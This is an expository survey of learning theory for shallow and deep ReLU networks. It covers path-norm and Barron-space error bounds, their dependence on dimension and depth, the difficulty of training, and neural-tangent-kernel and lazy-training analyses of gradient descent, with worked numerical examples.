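The Rademacher bound is multiplied by a constant c that depends on the activation and equals 1 for the ReLU, 1.5 for the sigmoid, about 2.7 for GELU and 5 for tanh. The bound otherwise keeps its form, except that the biases change ln(2d) to ln(2d + 2). The a priori theorem also holds, with a penalty level of (8c√(2 ln(2d + 2)) + 1)/√n. Because c is a constant in an upper bound, its larger value for tanh does not imply that tanh networks generalise worse than sigmoid networks. The construction requires an activation that approaches a straight line for large positive inputs and another for large negative inputs. All the common activations do this, but the squared ReLU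 is excluded because it grows too fast.

For powers of the ReLU, max(0, z)^s, Li, Liu and Shi modify the path norm by raising the length of each neuron's hidden-layer weight vector to the power s before multiplying it by the output weight. They obtain the optimal rate n^(−(d+2s+1)/(2d+2s+1)), again up to a logarithm. With s = 1 this is the rate for the ordinary ReLU. A higher power gives a faster rate because the corresponding class contains only smoother functions.

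*On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) covers these cases with a single definition. It penalises each neuron by its output weight times φ(‖w‖₁ + |b|), where φ is a positive, non-decreasing function that grows at least as fast as the activation. This always gives a norm on a complete space of functions. If the activation is smooth enough, a faster-growing φ also forces functions in the space to have bounded derivatives of higher order, so the penalty can control smoothness without changing the activation.

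However, changing the activation does not seem to improve on the ReLU rate. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) extends the lower bound on the metric entropy of ReLU classes to the deep classes for GELU, SiLU, ELU, leaky ReLU and several other activations. At fine resolution these classes are at least as rich as the two-layer ReLU class, so an argument based on counting functions, such as the minimax calculation, cannot give them a better exponent.

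## What the path-norm guarantee assumes about the target, the depth and the optimiser

The a priori theorem bounds the squared error by roughly γ/√n, where γ is the Barron norm of the target and n is the number of training examples. The bound barely depends on the input dimension d directly, but γ can grow with d, and n must then grow as γ² to keep the bound fixed. The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, and it assumes that training reaches the global minimum of the penalised risk.

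### Targets whose Barron norm grows with dimension

The Barron norm is hard to compute exactly, but the Fourier transform gives an upper bound. Extend the target f from the cube of inputs to all of space and write it as a superposition of waves, where the wave with frequency vector ω has amplitude |f̂(ω)|. E and colleagues recall an earlier result that f belongs to Barron space if

∫ ‖ω‖₁² |f̂(ω)| dω

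is finite. The Barron norm is then at most a constant times this integral, apart from terms for the value and slope of f at the origin. The square has a simple source. A wave varies in only one direction, so it is a function of one variable, and the ReLUs that build such a function have weights equal to its second derivative. For a wave, the second derivative is proportional to the frequency squared.

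The Barron norm of cos(x₁) is the same in every dimension. The wave cos(x₁ + … + x_d) has a frequency vector of ones, whose ℓ1 norm is d, so the integral gives d². No other representation avoids this growth. Along the diagonal x = t(1, …, 1) the function is cos(dt), and as t runs from −1 to 1 its slope rises and falls by a total of about 1.27d². A neuron with output weight a and hidden vector w changes the slope along this line only once, by at most its contribution to the ℓ1 path norm, |a|‖w‖₁. The Barron norm is therefore at least about 1.27d², or 12,700 for 100 inputs, and the sample size that the theorem requires grows as d⁴.

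A single-neuron target, max(0, w*·x) with ‖w*‖₁ = 1, has Barron norm 1 whatever the input dimension. E and colleagues trained penalised networks on this target and estimated the exponent β in an error that falls as n^(−β) with n training examples. They found 1.18 for 10 input dimensions, 1.23 for 100 and 1.02 for 1,000. These exponents exceed the guaranteed 1/2 because the guarantee covers every target in Barron space. The same target has infinite norm in the function space of kernel ridge regression with uniformly distributed hidden vectors, and the exponents for that method were 0.50, 0.35 and 0.14. In 1,000 dimensions, halving the error therefore took about twice as much data for the network and about 140 times as much for the kernel method.

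The sum of squared coordinates, x₁² + … + x_d², falls between these cases. For |x| ≤ 1,

x² = ∫₀¹ 2 [max(0, x − s) + max(0, −x − s)] ds.

Each neuron here has a hidden ℓ1 norm of 1 + s, including the weight on the constant coordinate that puts its bend at s. The total path norm is ∫₀¹ 4(1 + s) ds = 6, so the sum over d coordinates has a Barron norm of at most 6d. The diagonal argument shows it is at least 4d.

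Zhang, Zepeda-Núñez and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the mapping x ↦ Σ x_i²*, worked out how much data this target requires. They divided it by d, which keeps both its values and its Barron norm bounded. An error of ε on the original function corresponds to an error of ε/d² on the scaled one. Since the bound for the scaled function falls as √(ln(d)/n), the required sample size is of order d⁴/ε², up to logarithms. Doubling the input dimension d therefore requires about 16 times as much data, even though the rate depends on d only logarithmically.

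They also trained networks on this target, with 4 to 60 inputs and two hidden layers of 50d neurons each. They used Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. In the runs without a penalty, they stopped early and kept the weights with the lowest validation error. The table shows how the test error on the original function grew with d for a fixed data set of 100,000 examples.

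| Penalty | Growth of test error | Growth of path norm |
|---|---|---|
| None, early stopping | d^3.6 | d^1.1 |
| Sum of squared weights | d^3.1 | not reported |
| Sum of absolute weights | d^2.5 | not reported |
| ℓ1 path norm | d^2.1 | d^(−0.2) |

The last row is close to the theoretical prediction of d² times a logarithmic factor for a bounded path norm. In separate runs with 40 and 60 inputs, the error fell with sample size n as roughly n^(−0.8) without a penalty and n^(−1.0) with a penalty on absolute weights. Combining the exponents gives a required sample size of about d^4.5 without a penalty and d^2.5 with one (the paper's abstract puts the latter at d²). The researchers call this a very rough estimate because it assumes that the error is a simple power law in both d and n. They also chose the penalty strengths that gave the best test error. Even so, doubling the number of inputs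 multiplied the estimated data requirement by about 6 with the penalty, compared with 23 without it.

### Targets that are only smooth

Classical theories of regression often assume no more than that the target's partial derivatives up to some order α exist and stay bounded. Such functions form a Sobolev space. Li and colleagues analysed how two-layer ReLU networks with an ℓ1 path-norm penalty perform on them. If α is a whole number below (d + 3)/2, the squared error is of order

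n^(−2α/(2α+d)),

up to a factor of ln n, so the dimension is back in the exponent. At α = (d + 3)/2 the exponent reaches that of Barron space, because from this point on smoothness alone places the target inside Barron space. The table gives the cost for a target with two bounded derivatives, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Inputs d | Exponent for α = 2 | Data needed for a tenfold reduction in error | Smoothness α that secures the Barron-space rate |
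|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 18 times | 2 |
| 10 | 0.29 | about 3,200 times | 6.5 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 10²⁶ times | 51.5 |

Li and colleagues prove a matching lower bound below the threshold, so replacing the penalty with another method would not improve these figures for the hardest smooth target. The networks also have to be wider. The theorem requires a width of order n^(d/(2α+d)), which is about 720 neurons with 10 inputs, two derivatives and 10,000 examples, compared with about 55 for a target in Barron space. Above the threshold, the proved rate stays at the Barron-space rate however smooth the target is, even though the lower bound for smooth functions keeps falling as smoothness increases.

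Li and colleagues also report a 2022 converse result by E and co-workers that any function two-layer networks can learn without the curse of dimensionality must belong to Barron space. The path-norm account therefore explains good predictions in high dimension only for targets in Barron space, and ordinary smoothness does not guarantee that a target belongs to it.

### Deeper networks

E, Ma and Wang extended the theorem to residual networks, a standard deep architecture, in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Residual Networks* (2019). A residual network passes a vector h through L blocks. Block l adds U_l max(0, W_l h) to h, where U_l and W_l are weight matrices and the ReLU acts on each of the block's m neurons separately. A path from an input coordinate to the output can pass through one of a block's ReLUs or bypass them through the skip connection, which carries h forward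 unchanged.

The penalty in their theorem is a weighted path norm. It multiplies the absolute weights along each path, multiplies the result by 3 for every ReLU on the path, and adds up all the paths. The factor of 3 comes from the bound on Rademacher complexity, which the proof builds up block by block. A neuron receives the outputs of earlier neurons together with a linear function of the original input. Removing the absolute value around the earlier neurons' correlation with random signs costs a factor of 2, as in the two-layer proof, and the linear part adds 1. Since the norm already includes this factor of 3, nothing accumulates from block to block. Residual networks with weighted path norm at most Q have Rademacher complexity at most

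3Q √(2 ln(2d)/n),

whatever their depth and width. With the ordinary ℓ1 path norm, the available bound doubles at every block, including along the skip connections, and so contains a factor of 2^L.

If a residual network of L blocks carries a single number from block to block, and the path through each block's ReLU has a weight product of c, then its ordinary path norm is (1 + c)^L and its weighted path norm is (1 + 3c)^L. For 100 blocks and c = 0.01 these are 2.7 and 19, so the weighting raises the norm by a factor of 7 but removes a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, from the bound. For c = 1 the weighted norm is 4¹⁰⁰, and the advantage disappears. The bound is independent of depth only for a given norm, and the norm stays moderate only if most of the signal bypasses most of the ReLUs. E, Ma and Wang cite evidence that trained residual networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones.

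The theorem bounds the squared error of the minimiser of the penalised risk by a quantity of order γ²/(Lm) + γ√(ln(d)/n), where γ is again the Barron norm for two-layer networks. The proof takes a two-layer network of Lm neurons that approximates the target, cuts it into L groups and stacks the groups as blocks. The skip connections carry forward the unchanged input and a running total of the output. Each path then crosses only one ReLU, so the weighted path norm is exactly three times the original path norm. The theorem shows that depth does no harm on targets that a shallow network could already learn, but it does not show that depth helps. The bound also has such large constants that, with γ = 1 and 10 inputs, it falls below the error of predicting 1/2 everywhere only beyond 10 million examples.

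Yu (2025), in *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage not Overfitting*, studies fully connected networks without skip connections and targets that may themselves be deep. The targets belong to a generalised Barron space, defined by applying the Barron space construction once per layer. The penalty sums the products of absolute weights over all paths, with an ℓ2 norm for the first layer. Yu proves that a ReLU network with L layers of weights and width M in every hidden layer can approximate such a target with an error of order (L − 1)/√M. In the earlier bound, the rate worsened with depth, to M^(−1/(2(L − 1))) when all the layers are equally wide. For five layers and a width of 10,000, the width factor is M^(−1/8) = 0.32 in the earlier bound and M^(−1/2) = 0.01 in Yu's.

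The dependence on sample size is less favourable. For wide networks, Yu's bound on the squared error due to finite data is of order 2^L √d √(ln(n)/n), with a further factor for the norm of the target and the noise. Going from two layers to ten multiplies this bound by 256, and offsetting that takes about 65,000 times as much data. Weighting the paths would not help, because every path in a fully connected network crosses the same number of ReLUs. The factor 2^L arises because the proof doubles the bound at each layer, and it does not establish that deep networks need so much data. The √d may also be avoidable, since Liu and colleagues' ℓ2 bound for two-layer networks on inputs of length at most 1 has no such factor.

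### Reaching the minimum of the penalised risk

Adding the path norm to the training loss takes little computation. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but multiplying the matrices of absolute weights sums over all of them. Minimising the penalised loss is difficult because it is not convex in the weights, and gradient descent may stop at a point that is not the global minimum.

Because the guarantee depends only on how low the penalised risk is, a run that ends with a penalised risk Δ above the minimum raises the error bound by Δ. One can compute the penalised risk of the finished network, so a high value reveals a poor run. If the optimiser may not reach a global minimum, however, there is no guarantee in advance that the value will be low.

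Exact training is computationally hard in the worst case. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) recounts two such results. Blum and Rivest proved that training a network with only two hidden neurons is NP-complete if the neurons apply a step function. Froese and Hertrich proved that training ReLU networks is NP-hard even when the input dimension is fixed. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm solves every instance of these problems in polynomial time. Exact algorithms exist for restricted cases. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) gives one for networks in which each hidden neuron feeds exactly one other neuron, a class that includes two-layer networks with one output. Its running time is polynomial in the number of examples when two other parameters of the problem are fixed, but the exponent grows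 exponentially in one of them.

The penalised problem is hard partly because the number of neurons is limited. Ergen and Pilanci showed that, for a sufficiently wide two-layer network, a change of variables turns it into an equivalent convex problem. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay Requires Both Large Overparametrization* (2025) builds on this reformulation, as does Liu and colleagues' solver, which treats each possible set of active examples separately.

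Suppose a neuron is active on a subset S of the training examples. It outputs a w·x_i on those examples and zero on the others. If we replace a and w with the vector v = |a|w, the output on S becomes ±v·x_i, which is linear in v, and the neuron's contribution to the path norm becomes ‖v‖. Neurons with the same subset and the same sign of a can be merged by adding their vectors, which never increases the penalty, by the triangle inequality. Training then amounts to choosing two vectors for each subset, one for each sign, to minimise the training loss plus λ times the sum of their norms. The linear inequalities v·x_i ≥ 0 for examples in S and v·x_i ≤ 0 for the rest keep each vector consistent with its subset. With a squared loss this is a convex problem, and the penalty sets most of the vectors to exactly zero.

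As with that solver, the amount of computation depends on the number of subsets, which grows roughly as n^(d−1). For 10 inputs, doubling the sample multiplies this number by about 500, and for 100 inputs and 10,000 examples it exceeds 10²⁰⁰. The theorem removes the curse of dimensionality from the amount of data needed, but not from the amount of computation. *Path Regularization* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2021) extends the convex approach to deeper networks made of parallel subnetworks, with a path-norm penalty.

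Letting the width go to infinity also makes the problem convex, without listing any subsets. The unknown is then a distribution of output weight over all possible neurons, and the network's output is linear in it. Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, studied algorithms that solve this problem by adding one neuron at a time. Each step looks for the hidden vector u of length 1 that maximises

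|Σ_i e_i max(0, u·x_i)|,

where e_i is the current error on example i. This is the same maximisation as in the Rademacher bound, with errors in place of random signs. For the statistical bound it was enough to know that the maximum is small, but the algorithm has to find the u that attains it. The errors have mixed signs, so the search is not convex. Bach left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists that is accurate enough to preserve the statistical guarantee.

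In practice, people run gradient descent or Adam on the penalised loss. Wei and colleagues proved a convergence result for noisy gradient descent on infinitely wide networks, but the conditions for ordinary networks are restrictive. According to the 2025 paper on weight decay, the penalised loss has a favourable shape only if the network is very wide and the initial weights are large. This makes the two explanations harder to combine, because the implicit account usually assumes small initial weights.

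In one of the sum-of-squares experiments, ordinary training of a dense network missed a much better solution that the network could represent. Zhang, Zepeda-Núñez and colleagues first trained a "local" network, which applies one small network to each coordinate and adds the results. They then copied its weights into a dense network, set the remaining weights to zero, and continued training. With 20 inputs and 1,000 examples, the dense network's test error was far lower when it started from these weights than when it started from random ones. These runs had no penalty, so they do not test whether the penalised loss is equally hard to minimise.

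### Networks trained without the penalty

Even if the minimum were easy to reach, the theorem would not show which of the many perfect fits an unpenalised run finds. E and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Borrowing terms from mathematical physics, they call the penalised problem "well-posed" and the unpenalised one "ill-posed", because good results without a penalty depend on careful tuning. E, Ma and Wang likewise write that their theorem does not explain why residual networks do well without regularisation, and Yu makes no claim about unpenalised training.

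The guarantee would still apply to training without the penalty if the path norm stayed about as low, but on the sum of squares it did not. According to the fitted exponents, going from 4 to 60 inputs raised the path norm about twentyfold without a penalty and lowered it by about a third with one. Those runs used Adam and a standard initialisation, so they don't show what gradient descent does when it starts from small weights.

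## How gradient descent on very wide networks becomes a kernel method

The outcome of unpenalised gradient descent is best understood for very wide networks. With standard random starting weights, each weight of such a network changes so little during training that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, which is a kernel method. This lets us prove that training reaches zero training risk. However, the kernel is fixed before training, and for every such kernel some functions of small Barron norm are hard to learn.

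### Linearising the network

Let θ be the list of all weights and θ₀ its starting value. Near θ₀, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though not in x, and has one fixed feature per weight. The feature for the output weight a_k is max(0, w_k·x). For the hidden vector w_k it is a_k x where neuron k is active and zero elsewhere.

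The inner product of these features at two inputs is called the neural tangent kernel:

k(x, x′) = Σ_k max(0, w_k·x) max(0, w_k·x′) + (x·x′) Σ_k a_k²,

where the second sum runs over the neurons that are active on both inputs. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that this kernel governs training. Under gradient flow, the chain rule gives

df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σ_i e_i k(x, x_i),

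where e_i is the error on training example i. An error on one example therefore moves the prediction at x in proportion to the kernel between the two inputs. This equation is exact at every width, but the kernel depends on the weights and so changes during training.

If the kernel stayed fixed, the errors would obey a linear equation. The part of the error along an eigenvector of the matrix with entries k(x_i, x_j)/n would shrink as e^(−μt), where μ is the corresponding eigenvalue. Training would remove the parts with large μ first, which Jacot and colleagues offer as a theoretical reason to stop training early.

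### Why each neuron moves less as the width grows

Under kernel scaling, the network's output is 1/√m times the sum of m contributions, each of order 1. Suppose there are m neurons and a single input, x = 1. Every hidden weight starts at 1, and half the output weights start at 1 and half at −1, so the output starts at 0. To raise it to 3, the contributions must rise by 3√m in total, or 3/√m each. That is 0.3 for 100 neurons, 0.03 for 10,000 and 0.003 for a million. With 10,000 neurons, each weight changes by about 1.5 per cent and each neuron's term in the kernel by about 3 per cent, so the whole kernel cannot change by more than about 3 per cent.

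Jacot and colleagues proved a general version for fully connected networks of any depth. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel, which is random at initialisation, converges to a fixed function and stays there for any fixed length of training. Their proof assumes a smooth activation function, so it does not cover the ReLU, although they write that this assumption does not seem strictly necessary. According to *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* (2019), Arora and colleagues extended the result to unlimited training time for the squared loss.

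The hidden layer still contributes to learning under this scaling. Each neuron changes very little, but these changes add up to the second sum in the kernel, which is of the same order as the first.

In practice, people usually omit the factor 1/√m and draw the output weights with standard deviation 1/√m instead. The starting function has the same distribution, but the first sum in the kernel now grows in proportion to m, while the second does not. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), a survey with the same main title, notes that the initial kernel then diverges with width. The step size must therefore shrink like 1/m, and nearly all the learning takes place in the output weights.

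### The role of output scale

A network doesn't have to be wide to behave this way. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that essentially any differentiable model trains like its linearisation if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough number α. They call this lazy training.

The single-neuron model α(aw − 1) shows how a larger α reduces the relative change in the tangent kernel during training. Both weights start at 1, and the target value is 3. With α = 1, training must raise the product aw to 4, so both weights double and the tangent kernel, α²(a² + w²), quadruples. With α = 100, the product only has to reach 1.03, and the kernel rises by 3 per cent.

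Chizat and colleagues derive a general criterion. Training is lazy when

(distance from the initial output to the target) × (size of the model's second derivative) / (size of its first derivative)²

is much smaller than 1. In the example this ratio is 1.5/α. For a two-layer network with smooth neurons and a factor s in front of the sum, its expected value is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(ms). With s = 1/√m the bound vanishes as the network widens, so training becomes lazy. With s = 1/m, known as mean-field scaling, the bound does not vanish, and neurons can keep moving however wide the network is.

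Chizat and colleagues also tested whether lazy training is useful. They generated labels with a three-neuron network on 100 inputs and trained a 50-neuron network on 1,000 examples. The test loss rose with the size of the starting weights until it reached that of the linearised model. On CIFAR-10, a widened version of the convolutional network VGG-11 reached 89.7 per cent test accuracy with standard training and 61.7 per cent with lazy training. But the lazy network reached only 61.0 per cent on its own training data. They attribute this to a badly conditioned linear problem, so the gap in test accuracy reflects slow optimisation as well as poorer features. They also cite a method with fixed random features that had reached 84.2 per cent.

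### A small output layer

E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties*, fully analysed the two-layer ReLU network. Their inputs have length 1 and their labels lie between −1 and 1. The hidden vectors start with length 1 in random directions, and the output weights start at +β or −β. Gradient flow then trains both layers.

As the width grows, the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, divided by mn, approaches K_a + β²K_b at the start of training. K_a comes from the output weights and K_b from the hidden weights. Let λ_a and λ_b be the smallest eigenvalues of these two matrices and λ_n the smaller of the two. E and colleagues assume that λ_n is positive, so that the kernel can reduce every pattern of training errors. If the width m is at least a constant times n²λ_n⁻⁴ ln(n²/δ)/δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

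training risk at time t ≤ e^(−m(λ_a + β²λ_b)t) × initial training risk,

whatever the labels are.

The proof must show that the kernel barely changes during training. While the kernel matrix stays close to its starting value, the training risk falls exponentially. Each weight moves at a speed at most proportional to the square root of that risk, so the total distance it travels is finite. For β = 0, an output weight travels a distance of order at most 1/(mλ_n), and a hidden vector travels at most the square of that. In a wide enough network, these distances are too small to change the kernel matrix appreciably, so the risk keeps falling exponentially throughout training.

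In a test with 50 examples, 50 inputs and 10,000 neurons, the training risk on random labels fell exponentially for all six values of β tested, up to β = m. The theorem thus explains how a very wide network can fit random labels, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Because it applies even when the labels are random, it cannot explain why a network predicts well.

E and colleagues then compared the network with the random feature model that has the same starting weights but trains only the output layer. Under the same width condition and for β ≤ 1, the predictions of the two models at any input and any time differ by at most a constant times

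(1/λ_a) (1/√m + β + √m β³),

with probability at least 1 − 6δ. For β = 1/√m this is of order 1/(λ_a√m). More generally, the difference vanishes in the limit of large width whenever β shrinks faster than m^(−1/6), which is 0.1 for a million neurons.

Shrinking β alone therefore brings the network closer to the random feature model instead of making it learn features. A hidden vector moves at a rate proportional to the size of its output weight. Output weights that start near zero grow only to order 1/(mλ_n) before the network fits the data, and by then the hidden vectors, which have length 1, have hardly turned. Increasing β does not make a very wide network learn features either. For any β, the movement of every weight tends to zero as m grows, and the only change to the kernel is the added term β²K_b. The hidden vectors turn substantially only if they, like the output weights, start small.

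### How wide is very wide

The smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at most its smallest diagonal entry. E and colleagues note that the diagonal entries here are at most 1/n, so λ_n ≤ 1/n and the required width n²λ_n⁻⁴ is at least n⁶. For 1,000 examples, that is 10¹⁸ neurons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem actually requires even more. If a hidden vector is drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, the average of max(0, w·x)² is 1/(2d), so the diagonal entries of K_a are 1/(2dn) and the width must exceed 16d⁴n⁶. With 10 inputs and 1,000 examples, that is 1.6 × 10²³ neurons.

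The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In an experiment with n = 50 examples and 10 inputs, E and colleagues found that the network and the random feature model had almost the same training and test curves at a width of 1,000, which is much smaller than n⁶ (about 1.6 × 10¹⁰).

A more recent analysis, *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), needs much less width. It covers deep networks with fixed output weights and smooth activations, which excludes the ReLU. After T steps of size η, the mean squared difference between the predictions of a network of width m and those of gradient descent with its infinite-width kernel is at most of order d(ηT)⁴/m, with a constant that grows exponentially with depth. If the target lies in the kernel's function space, a width of order d n^2.5 is enough for a squared error of order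 n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, with no assumption about how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall. For 1,000 examples, n^2.5 is about 3 × 10⁷. The required width is lower partly because training stops after about √n steps, so the network does not have to track the kernel method until it fits the data perfectly.

### The function that a very wide network selects

If the output weights of the random feature model start at zero, gradient descent converges to the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared output weights, as in the linear example with two weights. So a very wide network has an implicit bias towards a small RKHS norm rather than a small path norm.

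For a single input, Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, describe the resulting function directly. After one subtracts a suitable straight line from the labels, the trained ReLU network is within order 1/√m of the function g that fits the data and minimises

∫ (g″(x) − f₀″(x))² / ζ(x) dx,

where f₀ is the network's initial function. The weight ζ(x) measures how densely the neurons' bends lie around x at the start, with each neuron counted by the square of its hidden weight. Curvature is cheap where many neurons bend. If the hidden weights and biases are standard Gaussian, ζ(x) is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², so curvature at x = 2 costs 25 times as much as at x = 0. With suitable uniform distributions ζ is constant, and if f₀ is also zero, the solution is the natural cubic spline through the data.

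Stopping earlier gives approximately a smoothing spline whose penalty is proportional to 1/t after t steps. In several dimensions the solutions are polyharmonic splines, which for suitable starting distributions are sums of terms proportional to ‖x − x_j‖³, where the x_j are the training inputs, plus a linear function. The functions that training can reach form a space whose dimension is on the order of the number of examples, however many weights the network has.

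For a network with one input, the path norm adds up |g″| instead of its square. When Parhi and Nowak compare a smoothing spline with a path-norm-penalised network, they are therefore also, approximately, comparing a very wide unpenalised network with a penalised one.

### A lower bound for every stopping time

E and colleagues used the closeness to the random feature model to prove a limit on what very wide networks can learn. Integrating the gradient flow of the random feature model gives

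g_t(x) = g_0(x) − Σ_i c_i(t) k_a(x, x_i),

where k_a is the kernel of its frozen features and the c_i(t) are coefficients. At every time t, the prediction is thus a combination of n + 1 functions, namely the initial function and one kernel function for each training input. The inputs and starting weights fix these functions before the labels play any part. The labels and the stopping time affect only the coefficients.

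E and colleagues then apply a lemma of Barron's about functions fixed in advance. For any n + 1 such functions, they conclude, some target with Barron norm at most Q lies at a distance of at least

κQ / (d (n + 1)^(1/d))

from all their combinations, where κ is a positive constant. The distance is the root-mean-square error, so it is not squared. Early stopping cannot help, because the bound holds for every choice of coefficients. For the network itself, one subtracts the small difference between the network and the random feature model. The hard target may depend on the training inputs and starting weights, so the theorem does not identify one function that is hard for every sample.

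The exponent 1/d comes from a counting argument. A d-dimensional cube has on the order of r^d mutually orthogonal waves with frequencies at most r in each coordinate. Linear combinations of n fixed functions cannot approximate all of these waves once there are many more than n, so they miss some wave of frequency about n^(1/d). In the function class for which Barron proved the lemma, a wave of frequency r can have an amplitude of about Q/r, which gives an error of order n^(−1/d) for fixed d.

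*Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider range of kernels, including certain neural tangent kernels. The function spaces of these kernels approximate two-layer networks poorly in high dimension.

### Comparing like with like

The 2019 paper contrasts this lower bound with the 2018 a priori theorem for networks trained with a path-norm penalty. It gives the theorem's rate as n^(−1/2) for the unsquared error, but the theorem bounds the squared error at that rate. Barron, in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, also states his rate for the mean squared error. The rate for the unsquared error is therefore n^(−1/4). With the lower bound as printed, a separation for large n requires 1/d < 1/4, which means more than 4 inputs instead of more than 2.

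The lower bound also needs correcting. Barron's lemma is for functions with a bounded integral of |ω||f̂(ω)|, but E and colleagues apply it to a class defined with |ω|² in place of |ω|. In that class, a wave of frequency r can have an amplitude of only about Q/r², so the counting argument gives a lower bound of n^(−2/d).

Barron space also contains functions that are harder to approximate than these waves. *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-Widths* (Siegel and Xu, 2021) shows that, on a bounded region, the best choice of n fixed functions approximates the whole unit ball of the ReLU variation space, which is equivalent to Barron space, with an error of exact order n^(−3/(2d)). For large n this is smaller than the printed lower bound, so that bound cannot hold as stated. With the corrected exponent, a separation from n^(−1/4) requires 3/(2d) < 1/4, or more than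 6 inputs.

The distribution of the inputs also matters. Barron's lemma averages the error uniformly over a cube, whereas E and colleagues place the inputs on the unit sphere and state the theorem without restricting their distribution. A function can have a large average error over the cube and a small one on the sphere, because the sphere has zero volume. The theorem also cannot hold for every distribution. If the inputs take only n values and all of them occur in the sample, the kernel functions can match any target exactly. The lower bound therefore requires inputs spread over a full-dimensional region.

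The factor 1/d makes the printed bound small for realistic sample sizes. The table compares it with n^(−1/4), taking κ, Q and the other constants to be 1 and ignoring logarithms.

| Inputs d | Exponent as printed, 1/d | Corrected exponent, 3/(2d) | Exponent with the penalty | Examples needed before the printed bound exceeds n^(−1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | about 10¹⁴ |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | about 5 million |
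| 100 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.25 | about 200 million |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.25 | about 10¹² |

With 100 inputs and 10,000 examples, the printed bound is 0.009, while n^(−1/4) is 0.1. So even if the printed bound held, it would not rule out the kernel method doing better at that sample size than the guarantee for the penalised network. We cannot do the same calculation for the corrected bound because its constant depends on d in an unspecified way.

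The thresholds of 4 and 6 inputs arise because n^(−1/4) is only an upper bound on the error of the penalised network, so they do not mean that kernel methods catch up in lower dimensions. Parhi and Nowak's theorem gives firmer evidence. They proved that linear methods have a slower worst-case rate when labels are noisy. This result applies in every dimension to a network in the kernel regime whose initial function is zero, because such a network is a linear method in their sense.

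E and colleagues trained networks of different widths on a single-neuron target until the training error fell below 10⁻⁵, and their results agree with this picture. Narrow networks had a small test error with or without a path-norm penalty, but very wide networks generalised poorly without one. The target depends on one direction w*, and in high dimension random hidden vectors are nearly perpendicular to it. With 100 input dimensions, the cosine of the angle is typically 0.1. If the hidden vectors hardly move during training, the network must approximate the target using features that each resemble it very little.

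### Targets that suit the initial kernel

Gradient descent does generalise well when the target suits the kernel. E and colleagues consider targets of the form

f*(x) = average over w of a*(w) max(0, w·x),

where w is uniform on the unit sphere and |a*(w)| is at most some constant A. They set β = c/m for a constant c and stop training at time t = √n/m. If m > n, the squared error is then of order 1/m + 1/√n, without a penalty and without the enormous width that the convergence theorem requires.

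The proof shows what early stopping contributes. With high probability, some choice a° of output weights for the frozen features has squared error of order A²/m and squared length at most A²/m. Write R(a) for the training risk of the random feature model with output weights a. Because this risk is convex, the quantity

t (R(a_t) − R(a°)) + ½‖a_t − a°‖²

never increases during training. The training risk is therefore at most R(a°) plus a term of order 1/(mt), which falls as training continues. The output weights also stay close to a° if t is small, which keeps their length and hence the generalisation gap under control. At t = √n/m the term 1/(mt) has fallen to 1/√n. For such small t, the hidden vectors have not moved far enough to change the result.

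Narrower networks have a weaker guarantee. For n examples and m = n^p neurons, with p at most 7/8, the best stopping time gives a squared error of order n^(−4p/7). With 10,000 examples and constants left out, the error is 0.07 for 100 neurons, compared with 0.01 for 10,000 neurons.

The 1/√n rate matches the penalised network's, but it holds for a much smaller class of targets. A single neuron is not in this class, because a*(w) would have to be concentrated on one direction. Learning such a target at this rate in the kernel regime would require drawing the starting weights from a distribution that already suits the target. E and colleagues call this "certainly impractical". They add that their analysis does not completely rule out gradient descent generalising better than the kernel method for some combinations of width, sample size and training time.

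### Moderate width

Ma, Wu and E (2020), in *The Quenching-Activation Behavior of the Gradient Descent Dynamics*, looked for such combinations in experiments. They write that very wide networks show no implicit regularisation, meaning no advantage over the random feature model. They initialised the output weights to zero, drew hidden vectors of length about 1 and used small steps to approximate gradient flow.

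Ma and colleagues first trained a network with 200 neurons and 100 inputs on the population risk, as if the sample were infinite. The target was a single neuron. At first the network followed the random feature model closely. The two separated around the time the random feature model stopped improving. By then a few neurons, which they call "activated", had large output weights, so their hidden vectors began to turn. The output weights of the other neurons, which they call "quenched", decayed towards zero, which left their hidden vectors almost frozen. In the end only two neurons contributed significantly.

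When the target was a network of 40 neurons, the number of active neurons was close to 40 for networks of width 50 and 100. When the target spread its weight evenly over a very large set of neurons, the network's neurons did not divide into active and quenched groups, and all of them changed smoothly.

With 200 examples and about 20 inputs, the behaviour depended on the width:

- With 9 neurons, the network had fewer weights than examples, and it again found a sparse solution.
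- With 30 neurons, it had about three times as many weights as examples, and the test error still improved substantially after the network left the path of the random feature model.
- With 150 neurons, the test error levelled off soon after that point.
- With 2,000 neurons, the network stayed close to the random feature model throughout.

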